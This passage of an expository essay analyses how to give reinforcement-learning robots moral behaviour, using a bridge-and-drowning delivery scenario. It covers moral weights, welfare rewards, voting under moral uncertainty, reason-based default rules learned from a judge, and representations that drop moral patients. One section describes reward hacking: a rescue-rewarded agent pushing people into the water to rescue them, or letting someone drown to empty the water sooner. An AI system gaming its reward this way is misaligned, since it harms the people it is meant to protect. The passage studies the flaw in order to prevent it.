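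The guarantee also assumes that some policy breaks no norm and earns the maximum praise. In a true bridge dilemma, no such policy exists. If the only way to reach a drowning person in time is to push someone else into the water, then pushing and rescuing gives −1 + 1 = 0, while waiting and letting the person drown also gives 0. Because the moral rewards tie, the agent chooses based on the reward for the delivery. Dargasz's agent avoided this problem because in her simulation it could wait a step and still reach the drowning person in time.

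### Adding moral weights

Now suppose the one in the water is a dog, and the designers multiply the reward for rescuing it by a moral weight of 0.3. The rescue totals $2 + 0.3w$, which beats the detour only if

$$w > \frac{5}{0.3} \approx 16.7 .$$

If a designer keeps a weight of 6, chosen when only people could fall in, the robot leaves the dog to drown, because 3.8 is less than 7. If she runs the algorithm again, it gives the higher threshold and the robot saves the dog. Oddly, giving the dog a lower moral weight did not make its life count for less against a late package, because the algorithm raised $w$ until the rescue outweighed the delay. Under the embedding, moral weights matter only in choices between moral goods, such as whether to save the dog or a person.

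This is tolerable for dogs but absurd for ants. On the illustrative figures used earlier, an ant's expected weight is one ten-millionth of a person's. The threshold for rescuing an ant would be 50 million, so the robot would give up any delivery to rescue one. It would also have to learn from penalties of 50 million alongside a delivery worth 10, which is difficult for most learning algorithms.

Designers could avoid this by weighting the two moral rewards separately:

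$$R_0 + w_N R_N + w_E R_E .$$

With $w_E = 17$, rescuing the dog totals 7.1, which just outweighs the detour, while rescuing an ant totals barely more than 2, which is not enough. The designers can set $w_N$, the penalty for pushing someone, as high as they like. If up to four people may be in the water, it has to be well above $4 \times 17 = 68$, or the robot will push one person to save the others. With these weights, the designers lose the proof that the robot always does the most praiseworthy thing, but they can state how large a moral gain has to be before it justifies a late package.

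Even a very large penalty does not work like a prohibition. A robot that minimizes its total penalty will push one person now if that prevents it from pushing two people later. Many people who believe in a duty not to push anyone would say the duty forbids this push too.

### Rewards that include the welfare of others

So far the robot gains or loses points for particular events, which somebody has to list in advance. Another approach is to reward it for how well things go for everyone affected. Parand Alamdari and colleagues developed such a method in work entitled *Be Considerate*. When the agent finishes its task, it receives an extra reward based on what the others can still expect to achieve in the world it leaves behind. In simplified form, this reward is

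$$\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathbb{E}\left[V_i(s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the final state, $V_i(s')$ is the return that being $i$ can expect from then on, and $\alpha_i$ is a "caring coefficient" that sets how much the agent cares about that being. The agent need not know what the others want, as long as it has a probability for each possibility.

Suppose the robot finishes its delivery and leaves an empty trolley on the bridge. A woman on the northern shore has a 0.6 chance of wanting to cross, and otherwise wants to walk along her own shore. Either walk is worth 5 to her. She can expect 5 if the bridge is clear, but only $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ if the trolley is there. With a coefficient of 1, leaving the trolley lowers the robot's reward by about 3 points, so the robot will move it if doing so lowers the reward by less, without anyone having to think of the label "the bridge is blocked".

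The coefficients $\alpha_i$ in this formula are the moral weights, and an entity with a coefficient of zero does not count. $V_i$ separately represents the size of a being's interest. On Singer's view, every sentient being would have the same coefficient, while on Kagan's, the dog's would be lower than a person's. In practice, the coefficient and $V_i$ are hard to separate, because doubling every number in the dog's value function has the same effect as doubling its moral weight, and no natural unit makes a dog's returns comparable with a person's.

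Adding up expected welfare can also reward killing. If an injured swan's expected welfare over the rest of its life is −2 and a dead swan counts as 0, the total rises when the swan drowns. Designers who only want to prevent harm could cap each being's value at its level when the robot started work, so that the robot earns nothing for raising it above that level. But someone who was already in the water then starts with a very low value, so the robot would earn nothing for pulling them out.

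A robot also has to estimate $V_i$. In 2019, Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed Empathic DQN, in which the agent constructs a state where it has swapped places with another individual. It estimates how much reward it could expect there by its own standards, then combines this with its usual estimate of its own future reward. In two small grid worlds, this reduced the harm the agent did to others.

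The method depends on the agent and the others having similar needs. Bussmann and colleagues assume that some rewards, such as the penalty for physical damage, apply to both. A waterproof robot that receives no penalty for falling into the river would assign no penalty to a person's falling in. The method also cannot determine which things are moral patients. The robot could just as well imagine itself in the place of a floating barrel, so someone still has to supply the list.

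Under a welfare reward, as under any sum of weighted interests, pushing someone in is also no worse than failing to rescue someone with as much to lose. Designers who think pushing is worse need to keep a separate penalty for it.

### Training under moral uncertainty

All these formulas require someone to fix the moral weights. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman suggested in 2021 that an agent could instead train on several moral theories at once. Each theory has its own reward function and a credence, the probability that it is correct.

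Suppose the designers have a credence of 0.7 in a theory on which only persons count, and 0.3 in a theory on which persons and dogs count equally. The robot can save one drowning person or four drowning dogs. The simplest approach multiplies the score each theory gives an option by the credence in that theory, then adds the results. Saving the person scores $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1 = 1$, and saving the dogs scores $0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$. The robot saves the dogs, although the designers think it more likely than not that dogs don't count. Multiplying each dog's weight by the probability that it is a moral patient gives the same total.

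The sum assumes that one point means the same in both theories, which is hard to defend when the theories disagree about what has value. A theory that recognises more patients will tend to have larger numbers and therefore more influence. One of Ecoffet and Lehman's methods, variance voting, rescales the theories before adding them. The agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_i C_i\, \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i},$$

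where $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value of the action according to that theory, $\mu_i(s)$ is the theory's average over the available actions, and $\sigma_i$ measures how widely its values typically spread around that average.

If the robot only ever faced this one choice, the persons-only theory would have values of 1 and 0, with a spread of 0.5. The equal-weight theory would have values of 1 and 4, with a spread of 1.5. After rescaling, each theory gives its preferred option +1 and the other −1. Saving the person scores $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ and saving the dogs scores −0.4, so the robot saves the person, and it would do the same if there were four hundred dogs.

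In a second kind of emergency, one dog is drowning and nobody else is in danger. The persons-only theory gives the same value to rescuing the dog and leaving it, so even a small credence in the other theory makes the robot rescue the dog, provided the delivery doesn't interfere. Designers who are unsure whether dogs have moral status will probably like this result.

The rescaling also has a drawback. Because $\sigma_i$ is an average over situations, a theory that is often indifferent has a small spread, so its few preferences count for more. Suppose nine emergencies in ten involve only a single dog and one in ten is the choice between the person and the four dogs. The persons-only theory is indifferent in the single-dog emergencies, so it needs a credence of only about 0.41, instead of 0.5, to decide the other choice. Designers could therefore change the robot's verdict just by changing how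 often lone dogs appear in training.

Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, Nash voting, gives each theory a voter with a limited budget of votes for an episode, and each voter learns where to use them. The voter for the persons-only theory would use none on lone dogs and save them all for the conflict. If the conflict is the only decision in the episode, both voters use all their votes on it and the theory with the higher credence wins, again regardless of the number of dogs. All of these methods also leave the credences to the designers, who may disagree about them as much as they do about the weights.

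### Rewards that teach the wrong lesson

A reward can respond to a relevant feature and still produce harmful behaviour. Dargasz trains a separate neural network to carry out rescues and rewards it only for getting people out of the water. She expects that a network rewarded for each person it rescued would learn to push people in so that it could rescue them, although she did not train one to find out. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

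She chose a different reward, which the agent receives only when the world changes from a state with people in the water to one with nobody in the water. If one person is already drowning, pushing in a second earns no extra reward and only delays the reward for getting everyone out, so the agent has no motive to push in that situation.

If everyone is dry, however, the robot can earn nothing until somebody is in the water. With a discount factor of 0.9, pushing someone in on the first step and pulling them out on the second is worth 0.9, while waiting for someone to fall in on the tenth step and pulling them out on the eleventh is worth only about 0.35. After the rescue, the robot could push someone in again and earn another reward.

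Dargasz ends each training episode once the robot has rescued everyone, which prevents it from repeatedly pushing people in and rescuing them. The robot could still push someone in once if an episode starts with everyone on dry land. The finished robot protects people from this by letting the rescue network take control only when someone is already drowning. The exploit could return if another designer used the reward in a robot without that arrangement, or in one continuous training run.

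Another flaw in the formula is that the robot also gets the reward if the last person in the water drowns. Dargasz describes it as a reward for having rescued everyone, but it requires only that nobody is left in the water, and her simulation removes people who drown from the map. Take the earlier case of two people on opposite sides of the robot, each two steps away, one of whom will drown after 2 steps and the other after 6. Saving both takes 6 steps, and the reward is then worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. If the robot instead goes to the less urgent person, it pulls them out at step 2, just as the other one drowns, and the reward is worth 0.9 because the water is empty. The drowning timers were not part of her network's input, which would have made this flaw hard to exploit. Adding them would otherwise help the robot save more people, but with this reward it would also make it easier for the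 robot to learn to let someone drown.

One remedy is to subtract a point whenever someone enters the water and add a point whenever someone leaves it alive. Pushing a person in and pulling them out then nets zero at best, and loses 0.1 in the two-step example. Saving both people earns about 1.49, compared with 0.9 for saving only one. A robot could still exploit this reward by parking on the bridge and letting nobody cross, which would prevent every fall from it. A welfare reward would discourage this, since the walkers want to get across.

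Dargasz suggests deriving rewards from human feedback or from a formal specification of the duty. She thinks a specification would probably reduce reward hacking, though it might not match what the people judging the robot mean by a rescue. Designers who keep writing rewards by hand can at least search for cycles in which an agent earns more points by causing a harm and repairing it than by doing nothing.

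### One number and many reasons

In August 2026, Knoks and Slavkovik raised a more basic objection to moral rewards by asking which parts of a reinforcement learning system can count as morally good, right or supported by reasons. If a reward function represents morality, an action is good in itself when its reward is positive, and right when it belongs to the policy that earns the most moral reward in the long run. The reward can't represent whether an action is right or required, because rewards come in degrees and being right or required does not. At best, it represents how good an action is in some respect, or how strongly a reason supports it.

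But the reward is a single number, so it leaves room for only one respect in which an action can be good. Knoks and Slavkovik illustrate this with the choice between smoking a cigarette and going for a run. Smoking is good because it is pleasant and bad because it harms your health, while running is uncomfortable but healthy. Likewise, on the bridge, a reward of zero could mean either that nothing was at stake or that the robot rescued one person and pushed another in.

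Knoks and Slavkovik also insist that moral rewards be separate from other rewards. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues taught an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, using a reward that the agent inferred from demonstrations. Because that reward mixes game points with the intended moral penalties, Knoks and Slavkovik see no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral. But a separate moral reward can still have unacceptable content. In an example by David Abel and colleagues, an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them, and it can ask. The best policy is to ask and, if the answer is "kill", to kill them. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that the example therefore treats the killing as morally right, which implies a very odd moral theory.

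Reward vectors answer part of the objection, because each entry can stand for a different kind of reason. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), presents a recent version of the embedding that handles several ranked values at once. Its example is a self-driving car with the values of safety, comfort and achievement, where achievement is the car's own objective, and the car's behaviour depends on how these values are ranked. As Knoks and Slavkovik describe it, the agent maximises the reward for the highest-ranked value, then for the next one, and so on.

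They think this partly accommodates different moral reasons, but they object to the fixed ranking. A child's welfare matters more than a dinner promise when the child is drowning, but in other situations the promise may matter more. This is a good objection to strict rankings, but it is weaker against vectors in general because the rewards can be combined in a weighted sum. Suppose the robot has promised to bring someone insulin, and stopping for a child would only keep the child's shoes dry. If the designers give the broken promise a reward of −5 and the wet shoes −0.1, a weighted sum puts the promise first. It can still put the child first when she is drowning and the reward for her death is −100. A reward can also depend on the state, so a promise made under coercion can have a reward of zero.

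An entry of −100 in a reward vector gives the strength of a reason, but not the reason itself, which is the fact that the child is drowning. If the designers combine the entries before training, the robot learns only from the total and has no separate estimates to explain its choice. It could instead learn a value for each entry and add them up only when it acts. Someone could then check that it chose the rescue because of the rescue reward, and see how much delivery reward it gave up. This is closer to Knoks and Slavkovik's goal of explaining an overall verdict by the considerations that contribute to it.

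They also object to counting the agent's own achievement as an ethical value, since it seems to belong to self-interest. When achievement ranks above another value, the car will sometimes sacrifice that value to do its job better. The original embedding avoids this by keeping $R_0$ out of the ethical return. But a delivery robot has no known interests of its own, and $R_0$ stands for the interests of its owner and of whoever is waiting for the package. If the package contains insulin, the person waiting is a moral patient too, and the designers should move part of the delivery reward into the moral reward.

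## Turning the features into reasons and obligations

Designers can write rules that link a morally relevant fact to what the agent should do, such as "if a person is drowning, rescue them", instead of giving a death a reward of −100. These rules have exceptions, and nobody can list them all in advance. The philosopher John Horty developed a logic for such rules in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), and Baum and colleagues based their design for a learning agent on it.

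### Default rules

A default rule leads from a fact to an obligation and holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. The bridge scenario needs two:

- The bridge rule, $B \to C$: if a person is on the bridge, push nobody off it.
- The rescue rule, $D \to R$: if a person is drowning, rescue them.

The fact on the left is the rule's premise and serves as the normative reason. The obligation on the right is its conclusion. Some rules may rank above others, and $\delta < \delta'$ means that $\delta'$ ranks higher.

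To work out its obligations, the agent looks for a set of rules $S$ that it can accept together. Let $W$ be its background information, which includes the facts of the situation and which obligations exclude each other. The symbol $\vdash$ means that what stands on its right follows logically from what stands on its left. A rule $\delta$ is

- *triggered* if its premise holds: $W \cup \mathit{Conc}(S) \vdash \mathit{Prem}(\delta)$
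- *conflicted* if the accepted rules rule out its conclusion: $W \cup \mathit{Conc}(S) \vdash \neg \mathit{Conc}(\delta)$
- *defeated* if some triggered rule $\delta'$ ranks above it and rules out its conclusion: $\delta < \delta'$ and $W \cup \{\mathit{Conc}(\delta')\} \vdash \neg \mathit{Conc}(\delta)$.

A rule is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A set of rules $S$ is a *proper scenario* if it contains exactly the rules that are binding given $S$. An ideal reasoner would accept such a set, and the conclusions of its rules are the agent's obligations.

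If someone is on the bridge and nobody is drowning, the only proper scenario contains the bridge rule. If someone is also drowning and the robot can fulfil both duties, it contains both rules. In the dilemma, $W$ also includes $\neg(C \wedge R)$, which means that the robot cannot do both. It could then accept any of four sets:

| Rules accepted | Binding rules without a ranking | Binding rules if rescue ranks higher |
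|---|---|---|
| none | both | rescue rule |
| bridge rule | bridge rule | none |
| rescue rule | rescue rule | rescue rule |
| both | none | none |

A scenario, or set of accepted rules, is proper when those rules match the binding ones. Accepting both the bridge rule and the rescue rule does not form a proper scenario because their conclusions together contradict $W$, and anything follows from a contradiction, including the negation of each conclusion. Without a ranking, each rule forms a proper scenario alone, and the robot picks one at random to avoid getting stuck between them. If the rescue rule ranks higher, it forms the only proper scenario and the robot must attempt the rescue.

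The bridge rule is still triggered even though another rule defeats it. Dargasz's program displays the rules as a graph and marks the true facts and the binding obligations in red. An observer can therefore see that someone was on the bridge and that the robot set aside its duty to them, which is the information the robot would need for an apology.

### From obligations to actions

The logic produces the obligation to rescue someone, but the robot must also select which way to step. Dargasz distinguishes moral constraints, such as not pushing anyone, from moral tasks, such as a rescue.

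A shield enforces constraints by removing forbidden actions before the agent acts. For a delivery robot on a bridge, one network estimates how likely each action is to push someone into the water. It learns this as an adversary, earning rewards for finding the action that pushes someone in. A separate delivery network ranks the robot's possible actions, and the shield allows the highest-ranked one with an estimated risk of at most 0.8.

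Emery Neufeld and colleagues had already used a filter with fixed moral rules, for example to stop Pac-Man from eating ghosts. But a filter can't enforce every duty. Suppose people who fall into the river can't climb out but never drown. The robot ought to pull them out eventually, but no single step breaks this duty, because the robot could always rescue them later. Dargasz therefore gives each moral task its own policy. Her rescue network takes control whenever the robot has accepted the rescue rule.

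At each step, the robot

1. reads the labels that are true in its present state
2. checks which obligations exclude each other, by comparing the next moves they allow
3. finds the proper scenarios and picks one at random if there are several
4. follows the rescue network if the scenario includes a rescue, and otherwise continues its delivery behind the shield.

In the second step, a constraint allows every move the shield classifies as safe, while a task allows only the move its network recommends. Two obligations exclude each other if they have no allowed move in common. Dargasz proves that the robot therefore never accepts a task together with a constraint the task would break. For example, if the rescue network recommended an unsafe move, the rescue task and the safety constraint would exclude each other, so no proper scenario could contain both.

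However, the check covers only the next move. If the robot could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time, it could fulfil both duties. But the rescue network recommends moving now, so the robot treats the duties as mutually exclusive.

In the earlier design by Baum and colleagues, every obligation acted through the filter, and designers had to specify the acceptable next moves for each obligation in every state. Dargasz's networks learn these moves.

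### Corrections from a moral judge

The robot starts with no moral rules and learns them from a moral judge, which can be a person, a group or a program. When the robot violates an obligation, the judge returns the obligation and the fact that gives rise to it. For example, the pair $(R, D)$ means that the robot should have carried out a rescue because a person was drowning. The robot adds the rule $D \to R$ if that rule is missing, and ranks it above every rule it had just accepted.

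Suppose the robot passes a drowning person on its way to deliver the package, and the judge returns $(R, D)$. The robot has not yet accepted any rules, so it adds the rescue rule without ranking it above anything. It learns the bridge rule in the same way. It then meets the dilemma and happens to pick the bridge rule. In Dargasz's example, the shield removes only the step onto the bridge, and the robot moves left, closer to its delivery address. The judge returns $(R, D)$ again, and this time the robot ranks the rescue rule above the bridge rule. It will settle every later conflict between the two in favor of the rescue rule.

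People give this kind of feedback naturally, since they can often say what someone should have done, and why, without having a complete moral theory. As Knoks and Slavkovik observe, the fact that people are dying can explain why you ought to donate to Doctors Without Borders, whether it matters because of bad consequences or because of respect for dignity. A utilitarian and a Kantian could therefore teach the robot the same rescue rule, although they might disagree about how it ranks against other rules.

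Such disagreements can remove the robot's obligations. If one judge ranks the rescue rule higher and another later ranks the bridge rule higher, each rule defeats the other in the dilemma. No proper scenario then contains either rule, so the robot has no obligation to the person on the bridge or the person in the water. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work. Dargasz avoids it in her experiments by using a program with fixed rules as the judge, but she ultimately wants people in this role. She suggests involving ethicists and starting the robot with a few rules that many moral theories support.

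### What the robot learned

Dargasz's main experiment used a seven-by-seven map with one bridge. One person walks across the bridge, and another walks along the southern shore until they fall in at a dangerous spot. She trained the rescue and delivery networks for 3,000 episodes each and the bridge-guarding network on 30,000 single steps from random positions. A judge that gave rescue top priority then corrected the robot for 100 episodes, and the robot learned both rules and their ranking.

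The robot delivered every package in 1,000 test episodes. At least one person ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the robot earned 631 rescue rewards. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times, which matches the 44 conflicts it detected, so the shield worked whenever the robot was able to obey it.

By contrast, Dargasz's ethical-embedding agent earned 874 rescue rewards without pushing anyone. The difference is partly due to timing. The embedding agent had learned where the stroller would fall and waited there, while the reason-based robot often finished its delivery before anyone fell in.

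The 44 pushes are harder to excuse, because the embedding agent waited for the bridge to clear and still arrived in time. Dargasz replies that this was overfitting, and that her judge knew neither the drowning time nor the chance that a collision would push someone in. She argues that putting the rescue first is reasonable under these conditions. But the judge's ignorance doesn't clearly justify rushing, since the judge also had no evidence that a short wait would be fatal. Someone who thinks harming is worse than failing to help would teach the opposite ranking, which might have produced as many rescues on this map without any pushes.

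Dargasz then put the robot into a world with chance events, without retraining it. Collisions pushed people into the water half the time, and anyone in the water could drown at each step. Each run had 1,000 episodes, all starting in the dilemma.

| Chance of drowning at each step | Rescue rewards | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 761 | 456 |
| 0.11 | 719 | 458 |
| 0.3 | 413 | 450 |

(The thesis also gives 0.1 for the middle run, but the surrounding text suggests 0.11.) The rewards in these runs fell as drowning became more likely, so they evidently reflect real rescues.

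The robot put the rescue first in every run, which Dargasz counts as successful generalisation. But a rough calculation suggests that it should have waited for the bridge to clear. If that takes one step, waiting multiplies the drowning person's chance of survival by 0.9 in the first run. The robot would then make about $761 \times 0.9 \approx 685$ rescues, 76 fewer than it did, and avoid 456 pushes. At a drowning chance of 0.3, it would make about 289 rescues, 124 fewer than it did, and avoid 450 pushes. Each push also puts another person at risk of drowning.

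The shield has a similar weakness. Its network trained in a world where every collision pushed someone in. If only half of the collisions had done so, the network would probably have estimated the risk at about 0.5, below the limit of 0.8. The shield would have let the robot walk into people even when nobody needed rescuing.

### Moving to a different map

Dargasz thinks that reason-based agents have a structural advantage because their rankings do not depend on the details of one training world. She tested how well their other skills transfer by changing a map with two bridges. In one test, she moved the dangerous spot from the shore to a bridge. In the other, she moved a stationary person from one bridge to the other.

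| Change and agent | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous spot, reason-based | 99 rescue rewards; someone fell in 396 episodes | 417 rescue rewards |
| Dangerous spot, embedding | 61 rescue rewards; someone fell in 791 episodes | 817 rescue rewards; someone fell in 817 episodes |
| Standing person, reason-based | 1,000 deliveries, 438 pushes | 1,000 deliveries, no pushes |
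| Standing person, embedding | 477 deliveries, 195 pushes | 1,000 deliveries, no pushes |

After the dangerous spot moved, the reason-based robot kept heading for the old location. Retraining only the rescue network fixed this, while the embedding agent needed a new ethical weight and complete retraining.

The case of the standing person is more troubling. Someone was on a bridge throughout, so the fact behind the bridge rule always held. But the bridge-guarding network had learned to block only the bridge where the person used to stand, so 438 pushes happened even though the rule was right.

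When Dargasz retrained only the bridge-guarding network, the pushes stopped but deliveries fell to 586. The delivery network still steered the robot toward the route that was now blocked, and the robot sometimes wandered into the water, so the delivery network needed retraining with the new shield active. A similar problem had occurred in an earlier test, when a delivery network trained without the shield made no deliveries once the shield was active. Separate networks can save work, but designers have to know which ones depend on each other. Dargasz notes that training on more varied maps could have prepared the networks for changes like these.

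On the larger nine-by-nine map, the reason-based robot made all 1,000 deliveries, and its 40 pushes again matched the number of conflicts.

### Rules for persons and animals

All these experiments involved only persons. Dargasz's proposal for a river with animals, which she has not tested, uses three rules:

- The general rule: if a living being is drowning, rescue it.
- The person rule: if a person is drowning, rescue them.
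- The animal rule: if an animal is drowning, rescue it.

Because the robot's background knowledge counts animals as living beings, a drowning dog triggers both the animal rule and the general rule.

Suppose a dog is drowning one step to the west and a person two steps to the east. The person rule requires a step east, and the animal rule a step west. The general rule also requires a step west if its network rescues everyone as quickly as possible by starting with the nearest. Without a ranking, there are two proper scenarios, one with the person rule alone and one with the animal and general rules together. The robot picks the second and sets off towards the dog. The judge replies that it should have rescued the person because a person was drowning. This single correction ranks the person rule above both others, because the robot had accepted both.

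The robot needs both parts of this ranking. If it had learned only that the person rule ranks above the animal rule, the person rule would still defeat the animal rule in the same emergency, but the general rule alone would also form a proper scenario. Because the general rule leads west too, the robot would go to the dog first about half the time. This gap could arise if the general rule had required the same move as the person rule when the judge made the correction. The robot's mistake would then have been to accept the animal rule alone, and the correction would not have mentioned the general rule. Designers should therefore check the whole ranking after each correction.

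With the complete ranking, persons and animals form ordered classes, so the robot saves one person before any number of dogs. It may also let a dog die when it could have saved everyone. In the same example, suppose the dog will drown after 2 steps and the person after 6. The robot could pull the dog out at step 1 and reach the person at step 4, saving both. Because the person rule ranks higher, it instead goes east and rescues the person at step 2, only two steps sooner, then gets back to the dog at step 5, after it has drowned.

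### Numbers, probabilities and urgency

The labels $B$ and $D$ don't show how many people are affected, so a robot that ranks rescue first would push three people into the water to reach one. The robot also ignores how likely anyone is to drown.

Dargasz sees some advantage in this. An agent that maximises rewards might switch from waiting to rushing when the chance of drowning rises from 0.1 to 0.11, a change that hardly matters morally. Her robot does not depend on such accidental thresholds. But she concedes that a larger change in the odds may justify a different choice. She relates strict rankings to the charge that rule-based ethics is fanatical because it refuses to break a rule even to prevent a catastrophe. The judge could revise the ranking after poor test results, but reversing it would affect every conflict, including those in which someone will drown unless the robot hurries.

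One remedy she proposes is to let the robot fulfil a duty well enough instead of as well as possible. Any move would count as fulfilling the rescue duty if its expected return was above a threshold. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1, rescuing the person in the last example is worth 0.9 at step 2 and about 0.73 at step 4, so a threshold of 0.7 would let the robot save the dog first. In other cases it would let the robot wait for the bridge to clear. Dargasz calls such a threshold an ethical hyperparameter, meaning a technical setting with moral consequences. The robot would also need a fallback for people who are far away, because a rescue at step 5 is worth only 0.66 and no move would count as fulfilling the duty.

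Another remedy is Horty's variable priority theory, in which the ranking of rules depends on the facts. The bridge rule could rank above the rescue rule when there is time to wait, and below it otherwise. This would also answer Knoks and Slavkovik's objection to fixed rankings of values, which applies equally to ranked rules. Both versions of the bridge agent use a fixed ranking. A variable ranking would need a label for whether there is time to wait, which the robot could only estimate while the drowning times were hidden.

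A strict priority for moral duties can also be too demanding. In another of Dargasz's tests, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The robot could have delivered its package on the way to the person by taking a slightly longer route, but it took the shortest route and left the delivery for later. The embedding agent did the same. Dargasz thinks the longer route may be morally acceptable, and suggests adding reasons for the robot's ordinary work so that a judge could sometimes rank those reasons above a duty.

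### Wrong labels and different ideas of a duty

Default rules are only as reliable as the labels that trigger them. If the robot mistakes a log for a drowning person, it will push a real person off the bridge to reach the log, because rescue ranks first. Designers could reduce this risk by adding a separate label for a possible person in the water and ranking its rule below the rule against pushing people off the bridge. The robot would then go to look without pushing anyone on the way.

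A missing label is harder to correct, because the judge has to cite a fact from the labels marked true in the current state. If the camera misses a drowning person, or the designers included no label for dogs, a human judge may know exactly what went wrong but cannot put it in a form the robot can use. Someone first has to repair the detector or add a label.

The judge can also object when the robot has the right rules, because the robot's networks may carry out a duty differently than the judge expects. Dargasz's judge expects the robot to stay off the bridge while anyone is on it, but the bridge-guarding network learned only to avoid pushing people, so the robot steps onto the bridge behind them. Similarly, the judge's rule is to rescue whoever fell in first, but the rescue network goes to the nearest person.

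The robot ignores these objections if it has already recognised the duty, which protects its ranking of the rules. Suppose it accepted both rules and went to the nearest person first. If it applied the judge's correction as usual, it would rank the rescue rule above the bridge rule, although the judge objected only to the order of the rescues. But if the robot ignores the correction, its behaviour never improves.

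Dargasz suggests deriving the rewards from human feedback to remedy reward hacking, and this would help here too. The same people would then teach the robot that it has a duty and what counts as fulfilling it. But the robot may miss better strategies that the judge has not thought of, so she considers starting from a formal specification and refining it with feedback.

### Weighted reasons

Knoks and Slavkovik mention other work that builds on normative reasons, including Faroldi's *Reasons-based artificial agents* (2026) and *Estimating weights of reasons using metaheuristics* by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024). The 2024 paper uses metaheuristics, which are general-purpose search methods, to find numerical weights for reasons. A ranking shows only which reason is stronger, while weights can also show by how much.

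Weights can express judgements that a fixed ranking of two rules cannot. Suppose a judge wants the robot to push one person off the bridge if that is the only way to save one who is drowning, but not to push two people to save one. No ranking of the bridge and rescue rules gives both verdicts. Let $w_B$ be the weight of the reason against pushing each person, and $w_D$ the weight of the reason to save each drowning person. If the weights add up, the two verdicts require

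$$w_B < w_D < 2w_B .$$

Weights of 2 and 3 satisfy this, and they also settle cases the judge has not considered. With two people on the bridge and two in the water, the robot would push, because 6 is more than 4. Each weight, unlike the total in a reward function, is attached to a fact, so people can see which reason decided the case.

Some of the new verdicts are hard to accept. With the same weights, the robot would push seven people into the water to save five, because 15 is more than 14. Choosing other weights does not solve the problem, because as long as $w_D$ is greater than $w_B$, there is some number $n$ for which the robot would push $n+1$ people to save $n$. Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that reasons are just numbers that can always be added up, and this example supports that doubt. Designers who want to keep the weights could add a default rule that the robot must never push more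 people than it can save, and rank that rule above the result of the addition.

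## Letting the agent learn the representation

In the designs described so far, people wrote the morally relevant features into the robot's state. A robot with a camera usually learns its own description of what it sees. A neural network called an encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, and the policy uses those numbers to choose actions. Designers then don't have to foresee every feature. But the encoder learns to keep only the information that improves its performance in training, which may leave out some moral patients.

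### How training on reward can erase a patient

A picture of a river contains clouds, reflections and coat colours that have no bearing on a delivery. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, use the reward to decide what an encoder can discard. Their method relies on bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent states. Formally, a way of grouping states is a bisimulation if any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same group satisfy

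$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(G \mid s_1,a) = P(G \mid s_2,a)$$

for every action $a$ and every group $G$. The second condition protects facts that matter only later. A drowning timer earns nothing now, but it affects whether a rescue will succeed, so states with different timers stay apart. Clouds affect no reward at any time, and the encoder can drop them.

Suppose the robot gains points for deliveries and for rescuing people, and loses points for pushing people. If two states differ only in whether a dog is drowning or swimming after a stick, each action earns the same reward in both. If the dog's condition doesn't affect the people or the robot, each action also leads to the same groups of states with the same probabilities. The two states are therefore equivalent, and the encoder can drop the dog's condition along with the clouds.

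The encoder can still keep information about a dog's condition if that condition affects something that carries a reward. If owners tend to jump in after their dogs, a drowning dog predicts a drowning person, so training can lead the encoder to keep that information. But the encoder keeps it only as a predictor of danger to the owner, and still discards the condition of a stray.

Exact equivalence is rare in a continuous world, so Zhang and colleagues work with a distance between states:

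$$d(s_1,s_2) = \max_a \Big[(1-c)\,\big|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)\big| + c\,W\big(P(\cdot \mid s_1,a),\,P(\cdot \mid s_2,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $c$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts, and $W$ uses $d$ to measure how far apart the two sets of possible next states are. Training adjusts the encoder so that the distance between two encodings approximates a distance of this kind.

Even patients that carry a reward can disappear from the representation, and those with the lowest moral weight disappear first. Suppose a rescue earns 1 point for a person and 0.3 for a dog, and $c$ is 0.9. The robot is standing beside the water and can complete a rescue in one step, so the states differ only in immediate reward. A state with a drowning person is then $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ away from the same state with empty water, while a state with a drowning dog is only 0.03 away. If the encoder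 merges states that are less than 0.05 apart, it keeps the person and loses the dog. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how much value such merging can lose, but the bound measures value in reward, so losing the dog counts as a small error.

Their practical method creates another risk because it compares only the rewards that the robot's current policy earns in each state, not the rewards of every possible action. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this can make two states equivalent even when the policy acts differently in them. For example, the robot might earn 1 point in one state by handing over its package to the east, and 1 point in another by pulling a person out to the west. If both actions end the episode, the distance between the states is zero, so the encoder can confuse a delivery with a rescue. This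 aliasing affects a person with full moral weight. Bisimulation is still used, and *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) presents it as a way to keep only the features that matter to the task.

### Correcting the reward afterwards

Suppose the designers decide a year later that dogs count, and add 0.3 points for rescuing one. If they leave the encoder as it is, the correction hardly helps. If a dog is drowning in one in twenty of the situations that share an encoding, reaching into the water earns 0.015 points on average. That is probably less than the robot loses through the delay, so it learns to ignore the dog. If the designers raise the reward enough to outweigh the delay, the robot will reach into empty water nineteen times out of twenty.

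The designers have to retrain the encoder, and what that requires depends on which data they stored. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues records the original observations, so designers could work out the new rewards for old recordings and train on those. A robot that saved only its encodings would have to gather new experience, and more dogs might drown in the meantime. Its logs would also have no record of the dogs that had already drowned, so the designers might never correct the encoder unless somebody on the bank noticed the drownings.

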